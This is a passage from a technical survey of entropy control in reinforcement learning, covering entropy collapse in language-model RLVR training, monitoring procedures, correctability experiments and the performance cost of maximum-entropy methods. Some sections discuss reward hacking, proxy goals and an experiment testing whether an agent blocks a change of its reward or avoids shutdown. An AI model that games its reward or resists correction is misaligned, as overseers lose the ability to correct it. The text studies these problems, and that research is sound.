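Clip-Cov ignores the gradient of a few tokens with high c_t. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings, which randomly select 0.02% of the batch's tokens (200 per million) from those with c_t between 1 and 5. KL-Cov instead applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest c_t, to discourage the model from moving away from the policy that generated them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists its settings as 0.02% of tokens and a penalty weight of 1.

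verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods in the verl training library, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did once GRPO's had levelled off. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 45.8% to 52.2%. The gain for a 7-billion-parameter model was smaller, from 38.6% to 40.6%.

Jin and colleagues found smaller differences when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with many methods. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The second column of figures is pass@64, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries.

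| Method | Accuracy | Solved in 64 tries | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 68.4% | about 0.37 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 |
| Bonus adjusted to hold initial entropy | 45.4% | 73.8% | 0.309 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.539 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5% | 74.4% | 0.197 |
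| Ignoring random positive-advantage tokens | 44.9% | 73.1% | 0.058 |
| Reweighting positive advantages | 45.7% | 73.2% | 0.187 |

Final entropy varied thirtyfold between the trained models, but accuracy varied by only about two percentage points. Keeping entropy up helped pass@64 more than accuracy. Ignoring randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages gave about the same accuracy as Clip-Cov, which suggests that selecting tokens by covariance isn't essential.

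The last method in the table gives tokens with positive advantages less weight when entropy is below a target and more when it is above. Jin and colleagues chose it because these tokens drive the collapse in entropy. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on those with zero or negative advantages.

### Rolling back after a collapse

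Some developers respond to an entropy collapse by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* while training a 9-billion-parameter research agent that could make up to 75 rounds of tool calls per task. When entropy collapsed and the score stopped improving, they restored the policy and the optimizer from step 20, raised the entropy coefficient to 0.005 and cut the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation tasks than the original run.

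Rolling back makes sense because an entropy bonus works slowly on a policy that is already nearly deterministic, as in the earlier two-action example. Petrenko and colleagues also found that collapsed models did worse when training moved on to a new task. But Tai and colleagues changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so we can't tell from their comparison which change helped. A second continuation from the same checkpoint, with only the learning rate changed, would separate their effects.

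They argue against using a strong entropy bonus from the start, because early training already explores a lot and extra randomness can interfere with newly learned skills. Waiting also has a drawback in this setting, where generating the data for one update took 25 minutes on average after the first five steps.

### Failures with high or rising entropy

Low entropy isn't always harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the problems on a standard mathematics test. Petrenko and colleagues found that a model's entropy throughout training is a better indicator of its final accuracy than its entropy at the end. A late fall in entropy made little difference if the model had already explored widely.

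In other runs, entropy rises as training fails. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied four combinations of model and dataset in which reward collapsed, and in each one entropy rose sharply at the same time. They estimated the effect of each sampled token s on entropy as

ΔH ≈ −αA [ π(s) L(s) − Σ_a π(a)² L(a) ]

leaving out the clipping ratio. In the three-token example, reinforcing the 90% token with an advantage of 1 lowers entropy by 0.04α, while reinforcing the 9% token raises it by 0.37α.

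YSS and colleagues then ignored tokens whose estimated effect was above a threshold, and training stayed stable in all four cases. When they also ignored the tokens that lowered entropy most, training collapsed earlier than with no filter, in one case after about 250 updates instead of 500. The results show that adding entropy whenever training goes wrong can make the problem worse, but not how common this failure is, because the researchers deliberately picked settings that collapse.

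A method that protects entropy can also fail to restore a model whose performance has collapsed. In a Clip-Cov run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the model solved 60.8% of the test problems after 3,600 steps but only 0.2% after 4,000, and it never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every response failed, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no high-covariance tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

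Template collapse is harder to notice because entropy looks normal. Wang and colleagues test for it by checking which prompt in the batch makes each piece of reasoning most likely. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, this is usually the prompt that produced it. If the model ignores its prompts, the test identifies the correct one out of 64 only 1.56% of the time. Across their runs, the best measure of this kind had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation is still too weak for the measure to replace a direct test of performance.

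An entropy bonus may contribute to template collapse. When all answers to a prompt earn similar rewards, the reward gradient is close to zero, but the gradient from the entropy and KL terms stays the same size and pushes every prompt's answers in the same general direction. Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the prompts with the largest differences in reward. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this raised the peak success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 28.9%.

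### A monitoring procedure

An engineer should record a baseline before training and then measure the following at regular intervals, on a fixed set of prompts so that changes in the training data don't affect the comparison:

- token entropy, calculated in full precision, both on average and at positions where the model chooses an approach
- training reward, and accuracy on held-out problems with one try and with many
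- the share of prompts whose sampled answers all earn the same reward
- the number of different approaches among answers to the same prompt, as judged by a person or another model
- the prompt-matching test for template collapse
- answer length, the share of answers that hit the length limit and the share in the required format
- how often tokens reach each clipping limit

No single measurement is enough to diagnose a problem, but together they narrow down the cause.

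| Entropy | Reward and accuracy | Answers | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Both rising | Several approaches remain | Healthy convergence | Leave the run alone |
| Falling fast | Both flat, below what similar runs reach | One approach; fewer problems solved in many tries | Premature collapse | Check precision, then roll back |
| Steady or high | Flat or falling | Varied wording that doesn't depend on the prompt | Template collapse | Drop prompts with equal rewards; don't add entropy |
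| Rising fast | Both falling | Long or badly formatted | Instability | Roll back; lower the bonus or upper clipping limit |
| Any | Reward rising, accuracy falling | A repeated trick or format | Exploited reward | Audit the reward |
| Any | Reward stuck near zero | Nearly all wrong | Task too hard, or a faulty checker | Use easier problems or repair the checker |

The fifth row matters most for proxy goals because an engineer watching only reward and entropy could mistake this pattern for healthy convergence. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends checking the components of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour as soon as reward rises while test performance falls.

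For premature collapse, Tai and colleagues use an explicit trigger. Let H̄ be average entropy and ā the average score for correctness, each over a window of w updates. The rule detects a collapse at update u when

H̄(u−w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u−w)| ≤ δ_a

hold for several checks in a row. The first condition requires a large drop in entropy and the second a flat score, so the rule ignores a drop that comes with better answers. They use the score for correctness alone, without bonuses or penalties for style, because those could hide a plateau. The thresholds δ_H and δ_a should be larger than the normal variation between checks, which an engineer can estimate from a stretch of stable training.

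The trigger can fire both when a model has collapsed and when it has learned all it can. Accuracy over many tries should therefore be checked before rolling back, since a drop below its earlier level means the model has lost solutions it could once find. If accuracy hasn't dropped and most groups of answers are entirely correct, the model may need harder problems.

An engineer who does intervene should start with numerical precision, since correcting it doesn't change the objective. The engineer can then adjust the number of updates per batch and the clipping limits, and after that add an entropy bonus with an adjustable coefficient. Changing one setting at a time makes it clear which one worked.

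### Entropy control and the model's goals

These studies measure accuracy, stability and variety, but they don't test whether entropy control changes which goal a model learns. A checker that grades only the final answer rewards sound reasoning and a shortcut that happens to work on the training problems equally. More variety might mean that the model keeps both, or that it words the same shortcut in more ways.

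Some studies measure whether a model exploits its reward, but most vary something other than entropy. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the direction of parameter updates changed much more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking. Ackermann and colleagues varied gradient and KL penalties.

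Çağatan and Akgün ran the closest test of entropy itself, a summarization experiment in which an entropy term failed to prevent over-optimization. Their reward came from a learned model, so the result may not apply to checkable rewards. A direct test would train the same model at several entropy levels, then compare the versions on problems where the shortcut and the intended method give different answers.

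## Testing whether the policy can still be corrected

An engineer can measure correctability by changing the reward and counting the samples a policy needs to reach the new goal. The reward-robustness theorems don't cover this, because they concern the return of a fixed policy.

### How long the agent takes to try the alternative

Suppose the designers swap the rewards in the two-action example after training. An on-policy agent can't detect the improvement in the second action until it tries it. If the reward gap before the swap was Δ, the soft-optimal policy tries the second action with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/τ)), so the average wait, in samples, is

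1 + e^(Δ/τ)

The table gives the wait for Δ = 1.

| Temperature τ | Average wait | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 149 | 447 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 66,000 |

The wait is much longer when reaching the new goal requires several unlikely actions in a row, such as turning back for a coin. At τ = 0.5, an agent takes five such actions in a row about once in 42,000 attempts.

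The swap also lowers the reward for the old action. If the new reward is below the baseline, this can move the policy away from that action before the agent has tried anything else. With the ordinary gradient, however, each draw of an action with probability p and an advantage of −1 lowers its log-odds by only α(1 − p), where α is the step size. At α = 0.1, and ignoring the entropy term, bringing the policy to even odds takes about 84 such draws for τ = 0.5 and about 220,000 for τ = 0.1. With the natural gradient, it takes about 14 and 93 draws, respectively.

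Rounding can remove even this small gradient. Petrenko and colleagues point out that 1 − p rounds to zero in single precision once p exceeds about 0.9999999, so the gradient on the chosen token's score becomes zero. This affected 30–40% of tokens in their experiments, many of them formatting or programming syntax. They fixed it by recalculating those terms in 64-bit precision, although this change had only a small effect on training.

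Punishment works only while the baseline is higher than the old action's new reward. Once the baseline falls to that reward, the advantage is zero. In GRPO, the advantage is zero from the start if every answer in a group takes the old action.

Punishing an action also doesn't show the agent which action would be better. When there are more than two actions, most of the lost probability goes to the alternatives that were already most likely, and one of those may serve another proxy goal.

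### The switch protocol

The following experiment measures correctability in a task where the engineer knows both the proxy and the intended goal.

1. Train matched runs at several temperatures on a reward that the proxy satisfies. Use the same network, data budget and set of random seeds at each temperature.
2. Save checkpoints at set times. Test each one in situations where the two goals conflict, without training on them, to confirm that it pursues the proxy.
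3. From each checkpoint, continue training on a reward that only the intended goal satisfies. In the cheese maze, this means moving the cheese out of the corner and paying only for reaching it.
4. Count the samples until the policy reaches a fixed standard, such as 90% of the best return a fresh run achieves, and stays there for several tests.
5. Train fresh runs on the new reward from random weights and count their samples in the same way.

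The result is a ratio:

R = samples to recover after the switch / samples needed by a fresh run

If a fresh run needs 2 million steps and a switched run needs 500,000, R is 0.25. If R is above 1, the designers would do better to start again. A value below 1 doesn't prove that the goal was easy to change, because a fresh run also has to learn basic skills such as moving and jumping. Comparing R at different temperatures is more useful.

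Some runs may not recover within the budget. Leaving them out would make the worst temperatures look better, so the engineer should report how many failed and compare medians. The test also needs many seeds, because when most of the delay is waiting for a first lucky try, the delay's standard deviation is about as large as its mean. For a twofold difference between two temperatures to be two standard errors from zero, each temperature then needs about 17 runs.

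### Separating entropy from other causes

High-temperature runs may be easier to redirect only because they have learned less. Engineers should therefore compare checkpoints with equal returns as well as checkpoints with equal training time. They should measure those returns with the policies' randomness turned off, since random actions themselves lower the return.

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) cites work linking it to growing weights and to a falling rank of the network's features, which means they vary in fewer independent ways. One way to check for this is to retrain every checkpoint on an unrelated task. If a checkpoint learns that task slowly too, it has a general learning problem, which may have little to do with its goal.

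If each run keeps its original temperature after the switch, the result mixes the effect of entropy during the first phase with the effect of exploration during the second. With two temperatures, the engineer can separate the two effects by continuing from every checkpoint at both temperatures, which gives four combinations.

Even at the same temperature, the policies begin the second phase with different amounts of randomness. Dividing a policy's logits by a constant removes this difference without changing how it ranks the actions. In the two-action example, the log-odds are 10 at τ = 0.1 and 2 at τ = 0.5, so dividing the τ = 0.1 policy's logits by 5 gives both policies the same probabilities. If the flattened policy recovers as quickly as the other one, training at a high temperature has left no lasting advantage.

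### Pretraining that keeps several options

No published experiment on maximum-entropy pretraining follows the whole protocol, but some come close. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) used soft Q-learning to train a simulated four-legged robot on a reward equal to its speed, in any direction. They then fine-tuned it in a wide hallway, a narrow hallway and a U-shaped maze. Over ten seeds, the pretrained robot learned these tasks faster than a robot trained from scratch with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy. Pretraining with DDPG gave a poor starting point because the robot had settled on one arbitrary direction.

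Haarnoja and colleagues cut the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.001 within the first 20 of 200 epochs of fine-tuning, so the benefit didn't depend on keeping it high. But they compared two different algorithms and didn't train soft Q-learning from scratch on the new tasks, so entropy may not account for the whole difference. The first reward was also the same for every direction, including the ones the hallways required. The robot therefore had to narrow what it already did, which is easier than replacing a proxy with a goal it had never pursued.

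A maximum-entropy policy can still settle on one way of doing a task. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar et al. (2020) trained soft actor-critic to cross an open square to the opposite corner, and it took a nearly straight path almost every time. Their method, SMERL, gives the policy an extra input z that stays fixed for a whole episode. A second network predicts z from the states the agent visits. The policy gets a bonus when z is easy to predict, but only if its return is within a set distance ε of the best known return, so the method favours different ways of doing the task well.

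Kumar and colleagues trained five such variants on each of three simulated robots, then added an obstacle, pushed a joint or disabled some motors. They ran each variant for one episode and kept the best. SMERL did at least as well as soft actor-critic on all the tests, averaged over three seeds. The best variant in training was often not the best after the change. On one robot, the variant that did best in training scored −72 with no added force but −424 under a moderate force, where another variant scored −223.

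Choosing among SMERL's stored solutions takes five episodes, far fewer than retraining. The theory behind SMERL covers changes in reward, but the experiments changed only the environment and the robot's body. SMERL also can't be relied on to store both goals in the coin game, because its second network can't use the states visited in training to tell the goals apart.

### The 2026 checkpoint study

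Language models often go through supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested whether too much supervised training harms the reinforcement learning that follows. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 programming problems, took checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data (epochs), and trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table shows averages over three seeds. The last column uses 128 answers per problem instead of 20.

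| Supervised epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Solved in one try before GRPO | Peak solved in ten tries during GRPO | Solved in ten tries after GRPO, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint that looked best before reinforcement learning had the lowest entropy and the worst result afterwards. GRPO also widened the entropy gap. On the test problem with the least entropy, the 1.0-epoch model had 4.3 times as much entropy as the 5.8-epoch model at step 10 and 12.3 times as much at step 400.

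Aphale and Liu blame groups of answers that all earn the same reward. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight gives no signal with probability

(1 − p)^8 + p^8

More than half of groups give no signal when the success rate p is below 8.3%. In one seed, the 5.8-epoch model's success rate had fallen to 2% by step 200, and at that rate 85% of groups give no signal. This helps explain why the model struggled to recover, but not why its success rate fell initially, because producing more uniform answers doesn't by itself make them wrong more often.

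The result is considerably weaker in the larger evaluation, where the gap between the first and last checkpoints shrinks from 32.5 percentage points to 4.4 and the 1.9-epoch checkpoint scores highest. The 5.8-epoch model also scores higher in this evaluation than at its supposed peak during training.

A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed no such decline. Between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, its peak result rose slightly, from 86.1% to 88.8%, while its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 nats. Before GRPO, it solved at least 35% of problems in one try, so few of its groups lacked a signal.

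Aphale and Liu also tried to restore entropy in the 5.8-epoch Qwen model with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token. Raising entropy this way did not make the model easier to train. In a single seed, the smoothed model solved 60% of problems in one try before GRPO, but during GRPO it never solved more than 21.4%, even with ten tries per problem. They argue that smoothing moves probability from correct tokens to useless ones, but this does not easily account for the high score before GRPO.

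Both stages rewarded correct programs, so the study measures how well a model continues to learn the same task. It doesn't show how readily a model gives up a proxy.

### Does entropy cause easier correction?

Supervised training changes much more than entropy, so the checkpoint study can't establish a cause. Petrenko and colleagues' finding that collapsed models did worse on a second task has a similar weakness. They used a different algorithm for each model in both stages, so the difference in performance may have arisen during the second stage.

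Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their PPO policies added Gaussian noise to each chosen movement, so entropy depended only on the noise's standard deviation, σ. The researchers trained 30 policies to move a simulated robot arm to target positions, locked the arm's base joint, and continued training from those policies in four ways. Three used entropy coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the fourth reset σ to its initial value of 1.0. The policies with the reset solved the new task within about 100 iterations, well ahead of the others.

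The same ordering held on a real arm. Over 50 targets, the policy with the reset scored 0.045 on average, while the best of the others scored −0.009. But Grieco and colleagues tested only one policy per method, trained for just 100 iterations, so this comparison can't show how much the result varies between training runs or whether the others would have caught up.

Since every method started from the same policies, the difference must come from what happened after the joint was locked. This suggests that randomness during retraining can speed up adaptation even if the policy had little randomness before. However, locking the joint changed only how the arm could reach its goal, not the goal itself.

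Grieco and colleagues also found that σ can explain apparent differences in plasticity. In a walking task where the friction of the ground changed every 2 million steps, a penalty on large weights prevented PPO's performance from collapsing. Standard PPO did equally well when they made its σ follow the same course as in the penalized runs. They also proved that, under some conditions, as σ shrinks, the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the sharpness of the optimization landscape at least as fast as 1/σ². For Gaussian policies, low entropy may therefore be one cause of lost plasticity. An engineer who corrects for plasticity could then remove part of the effect they want to measure.

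If randomness matters mainly during retraining, designers could let entropy fall in ordinary training and raise the temperature when they change the reward. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, derive how much to raise it. In their bound, each round of learning costs at most

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

where ξ is how far the best policy has just moved, λ is the entropy weight, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of adapting slowly and the second is the cost of unnecessary randomness. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so a change four times as large calls for twice the entropy weight.

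The proof ties the learning rate to λ, and the formula's first term comes from the learning rate, so the formula doesn't isolate the benefit of entropy. The experiments are better evidence because they varied only the entropy weight. Across 12 tasks, recovery from abrupt changes was faster when the weight was adjusted to the size of the change.

An agent can learn to prepare for a change of task. In an experiment in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), the task changed at episode 500 of every lifetime. A few episodes before the change, a reward function learned over many lifetimes began to penalize the agent's settled behaviour. This raised the policy's entropy, and the agent recovered faster than the baselines. Designers who plan a correction know when it will happen, so they can raise the temperature themselves.

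Raising the temperature late in training makes a policy vary its current behaviour, but it can't restore a skill that the network has lost or never learned. Adding noise to a robot that has only learned to run north won't immediately make it run south. High entropy throughout training is therefore most useful when it keeps the policy practising alternative skills, as it did for the four-legged robot. An engineer can also save early checkpoints and retrain from one, much as Tai and colleagues did after an entropy collapse.

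### Easy retraining and accepting correction

The switch protocol assumes that the designers can change the reward and continue training no matter what the agent does. A low R means only that the new reward changes the policy quickly once training resumes. It doesn't show whether the agent would prevent training from resuming if it could, for example by avoiding shutdown or blocking the update.

To test whether the agent accepts a change of reward, the engineer could add an action that blocks the change, let the agent learn what the action does, and record how often the agent uses it at each temperature. Learning speed is not enough to show acceptance, because a policy that needs very few samples to learn a new goal might still block the change whenever it can, while one that learns slowly might never interfere.

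A policy that quickly learns the intended goal from a corrected reward may also lose it just as quickly if the next reward is flawed.

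## What entropy costs in performance

A policy that keeps trying other actions loses reward whenever those actions are worse. There is a theoretical upper bound on how much reward the soft-optimal policy can lose, but it is often too loose to be useful, and the actual loss can be large in tasks that need precision.

### The standard bound

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) gives the usual bound. If the agent has |A| actions and maximizes the maximum-entropy return, its ordinary return falls short of the best possible by at most

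τ log|A| / (1 − γ)

The proof is short. Let J be a policy's ordinary return and H its total discounted entropy. Write π* for the policy with the highest ordinary return and π_τ for the soft-optimal one. Then

J(π*) ≤ J(π*) + τH(π*) ≤ J(π_τ) + τH(π_τ) ≤ J(π_τ) + τ log|A| / (1 − γ)

The first step holds because entropy is never negative when the number of actions is finite, and the second because π_τ maximizes the sum of return and entropy. The third holds because the entropy of each choice is at most log|A| and the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ). The same bound applies to a policy that has converged under an ordinary entropy bonus, since no action is then better than the policy's average by more than τ log|A|.

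Experiments on game benchmarks often use τ = 0.01, 15 actions and γ = 0.999, which gives a bound of 0.01 × ln 15 / (1 − 0.999), or about 27. Completing a level of CoinRun earns a reward of 10. The bound guarantees nothing here, because even an agent that never reached a coin would satisfy it.

With a maximum-entropy return, such a failure is quite possible. An agent that found a safe spot and pressed buttons at random forever would collect 27 in entropy reward, more than the coin is worth. The coin agents described earlier trained with an ordinary entropy bonus, so they had no such incentive.

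### When the real loss is much smaller

With two actions whose values differ by Δ, the agent loses on average

Δ / (1 + e^(Δ/τ))

per choice. For Δ = 1 and τ = 0.1 this is 0.00005, while the bound for a single choice allows 0.07. A small gap is also cheap, because the mistake itself costs little. The loss is largest when Δ is about 1.3τ, and even then it is only 0.28τ.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general result for problems with finitely many states and actions. As the temperature τ falls, the performance loss eventually shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and a worse one in any state. They also prove a lower bound that shrinks at the same exponential rate.

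The exponential saving is large only when the temperature is well below the smallest gap. In CoinRun, wasting one step delays the coin and lowers the return by about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, which is the same as the temperature, so the saving is still small.

The performance loss grows with the number of actions. If one action beats a single alternative by 2τ, the agent picks the alternative 12% of the time. If it beats 14 alternatives by the same margin, the agent picks one of them 65% of the time. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) calls this the main drawback of softmax policies and uses a different measure of entropy.

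### How future entropy can favour a bad choice

The standard bound doesn't cover continuous actions, such as motor speeds, because a deterministic policy over them has an entropy of minus infinity, so the first step of the proof fails. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows what can go wrong, using an example small enough to work through by hand.

An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad state. It then picks again. In the bad state, every number gives a reward of −1. In the good state, numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 give a reward of 1, and all others give −20. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

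The entropy of a uniform choice from an interval is the logarithm of its width. In the good state, the agent has to stay within an interval of width 0.2, so the state's soft value is 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61. In the bad state, it can use the whole range, so the soft value is −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The bad state therefore has the higher soft value, although its reward is 2 lower.

After discounting, the odds are 1.35 to 1 in favour of the bad state, so the soft-optimal policy goes there 57% of the time and earns about −0.15 on average, when it could have earned 1. More data wouldn't help, because training is meant to find this policy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, soft actor-critic centred its choices in the wrong half of the range and nearly always ended with −1, while PPO learned the right choice.

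The preference reverses when τ falls below 2/log 10, or about 0.87. More generally, a step that allows only a fraction f of the action range has log(1/f) less entropy than one that allows the full range. The agent prefers the precise step only if its reward is at least τ log(1/f) higher. If four motors must each stay within a tenth of their range, that margin is 9.2τ.

An ordinary bonus avoids most of this problem. At the same temperature of 1, the agent would compare only the two states' rewards and choose the good state 88% of the time.

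Zhang and colleagues also prove that they can build such a trap into any task with continuous actions. By inserting extra states after a chosen state, they can make the soft-optimal policy at the chosen state follow any distribution, without changing which policy earns the most reward. By doing this at every state, they can make the soft-optimal policy earn as little as the worst policy in the original task. They tailor the inserted states to the temperature, so the theorem shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

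### Failures on tasks that need precision

To test whether this happens in more realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic at τ = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five seeds. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a four-rotor drone along a path, and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and making the one-legged Hopper hop.

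The quadrotor experiments used two models. In the simple one, two rotors were fixed and the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, and soft actor-critic learned quickly. In the realistic one, the agent had to set all four rotor speeds. Soft actor-critic always failed on this model, while PPO could learn the task from the same starting conditions.

PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many ways besides entropy, so comparing them doesn't by itself identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence with a second value network, trained on the same data without the entropy reward. At one moment, when the vehicle was about to leave the track, this network gave high values only to a small set of actions that steered the vehicle back while braking, which PPO had also learned to do. The soft values were higher for driving further off the track, where the policy would be more random.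 Soft actor-critic had therefore collected the data it needed to learn the right actions, but the entropy reward led it to favour the wrong ones.

They then modified soft actor-critic to use the plain values in states where the two networks' outputs differed greatly, and called the result SAC-AdaEnt. They made the same change to soft Q-learning. The table shows average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

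| | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic τ | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

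Dropping future entropy where it distorted the values helped both algorithms on both precise tasks, which supports the explanation. The evidence is not overwhelming, because with five seeds per row, the gain for soft actor-critic is only about 1.5 standard errors on the vehicle and 2 on the quadrotor. Automatic tuning was not a substitute, since it made the quadrotor results worse. The modification is also hard to scale, because it requires comparing the two sets of values across the actions in each state.

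Soft actor-critic can sometimes learn to control a quadcopter's rotors directly. In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025) used automatic entropy tuning to train it to hover at a fixed point, then ran the trained policy without randomness. Its reward was about 2,750,000, compared with 175,000 for TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy.

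That ratio exaggerates the difference in how well the two algorithms fly. The reward includes a term 1/(7e), where e is the distance to the target in metres, so it rises steeply very close to the target. Hovering steadily 0.4 mm from the target would be enough for TD3's score, and 0.03 mm would be enough for soft actor-critic's. The recovery tests are better evidence of a difference, because soft actor-critic recovered from a starting point well outside its training range, while TD3 crashed from a closer one. A fixed entropy weight did poorly in a larger training area. Hovering differs from following a path, and Mahran and colleagues didn't test PPO, so their results don't contradict the failures above.

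### Leaving future entropy out

In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) tested a simpler remedy. Their method, SACLite, keeps entropy in soft actor-critic's policy update but removes it from the value function, which makes it similar to an ordinary entropy bonus.

In one test, the agent had to walk to the end of a five-cell chain and received a penalty of 0.05 for each step on the way. With the temperature fixed at τ = 0.2, random movement earned an entropy reward of 0.14 per step, for a net gain of 0.09, so the agent had an incentive never to finish. Soft actor-critic made almost no progress at this temperature, while SACLite learned the task.

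A simulated two-legged robot collected entropy reward by doing the splits and staying on the ground until time ran out, because falling over would have ended the episode. Automatic tuning had made the entropy reward very small by 2 million steps, but the robot still hadn't fully recovered.

On a wide range of control tasks, SACLite generally did as well as soft actor-critic or better, and it kept some of the robustness that people attribute to maximum-entropy training. When Yu and colleagues added an obstacle to a navigation task after training, SACLite scored 9.68 and soft actor-critic 9.46, down from about 10.3 without the obstacle. An engineer who wants randomness for its own sake can therefore usually leave future entropy out of the return.

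### Training randomly and acting deterministically

The usual way to address lost performance is to train a random policy and then remove the randomness. *Soft Actor-Critic* recommends this, and using the average action instead of a random one generally raised the return on a four-legged robot called Ant. But the paper warns that the average action does not, in general, maximize return.

Removing the randomness prevents slips, but it doesn't correct a preference that training got wrong. In the example with the good and bad states, the random policy reaches the good state 43% of the time. A deterministic version that always takes the most likely action goes to the bad state every time, so the return falls from −0.15 to −1.

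Even without a reward for future entropy, a policy learns to allow for its own noise. An agent that sometimes stumbles should keep away from a cliff edge, and it will still take the longer route after the stumbling stops. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) found that the difference in return between noisy policies and their deterministic versions grew with the noise on three simulated robots. With noise added to the policy's parameters, the best deterministic policies came from intermediate variances, 10 on one robot and 1 on the other two, out of values from 0.01 to 100. To guarantee a small error after the noise is removed, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shrinks the noise in proportion to the allowed error.

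A deterministic policy also loses most of the protection described by the reward-robustness theorems, because that protection depends on how randomly the policy actually acts. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 2, the random policy had a guaranteed return of 0.56. Always taking the first action raises the KL penalty to 2 log 2 = 1.39, so the guarantee falls to 1 − 1.39 = −0.39.

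As in the earlier example with two possible goals, a deterministic policy without memory can't try the second goal after the first one fails. In a similar case in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), the best such policy earns about ½, while an agent with memory can earn nearly 1. Random policies without memory fail there too.

Acting deterministically is still sensible where a mistake could do serious harm, provided the engineer tests the deterministic version separately. Keeping the stochastic version as well makes it easier to resume training if the reward turns out to be wrong.

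### What annealing gives up

Annealing removes the randomness gradually, so the policy can adjust. Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, split the remaining error into the distance from the soft-optimal policy, which training reduces, and the bias from the entropy term, which only a lower temperature reduces. At a fixed temperature, training converges exponentially fast to the soft-optimal policy, so the bias remains. If the temperature follows the schedule τ = 1/(1 + s), where s is training time, training converges to the best ordinary return, and the error shrinks like 1/s when the actions are discrete. For continuous actions they use the slower schedule 1/√(1 + s), and the error shrinks roughly like 1/√s.

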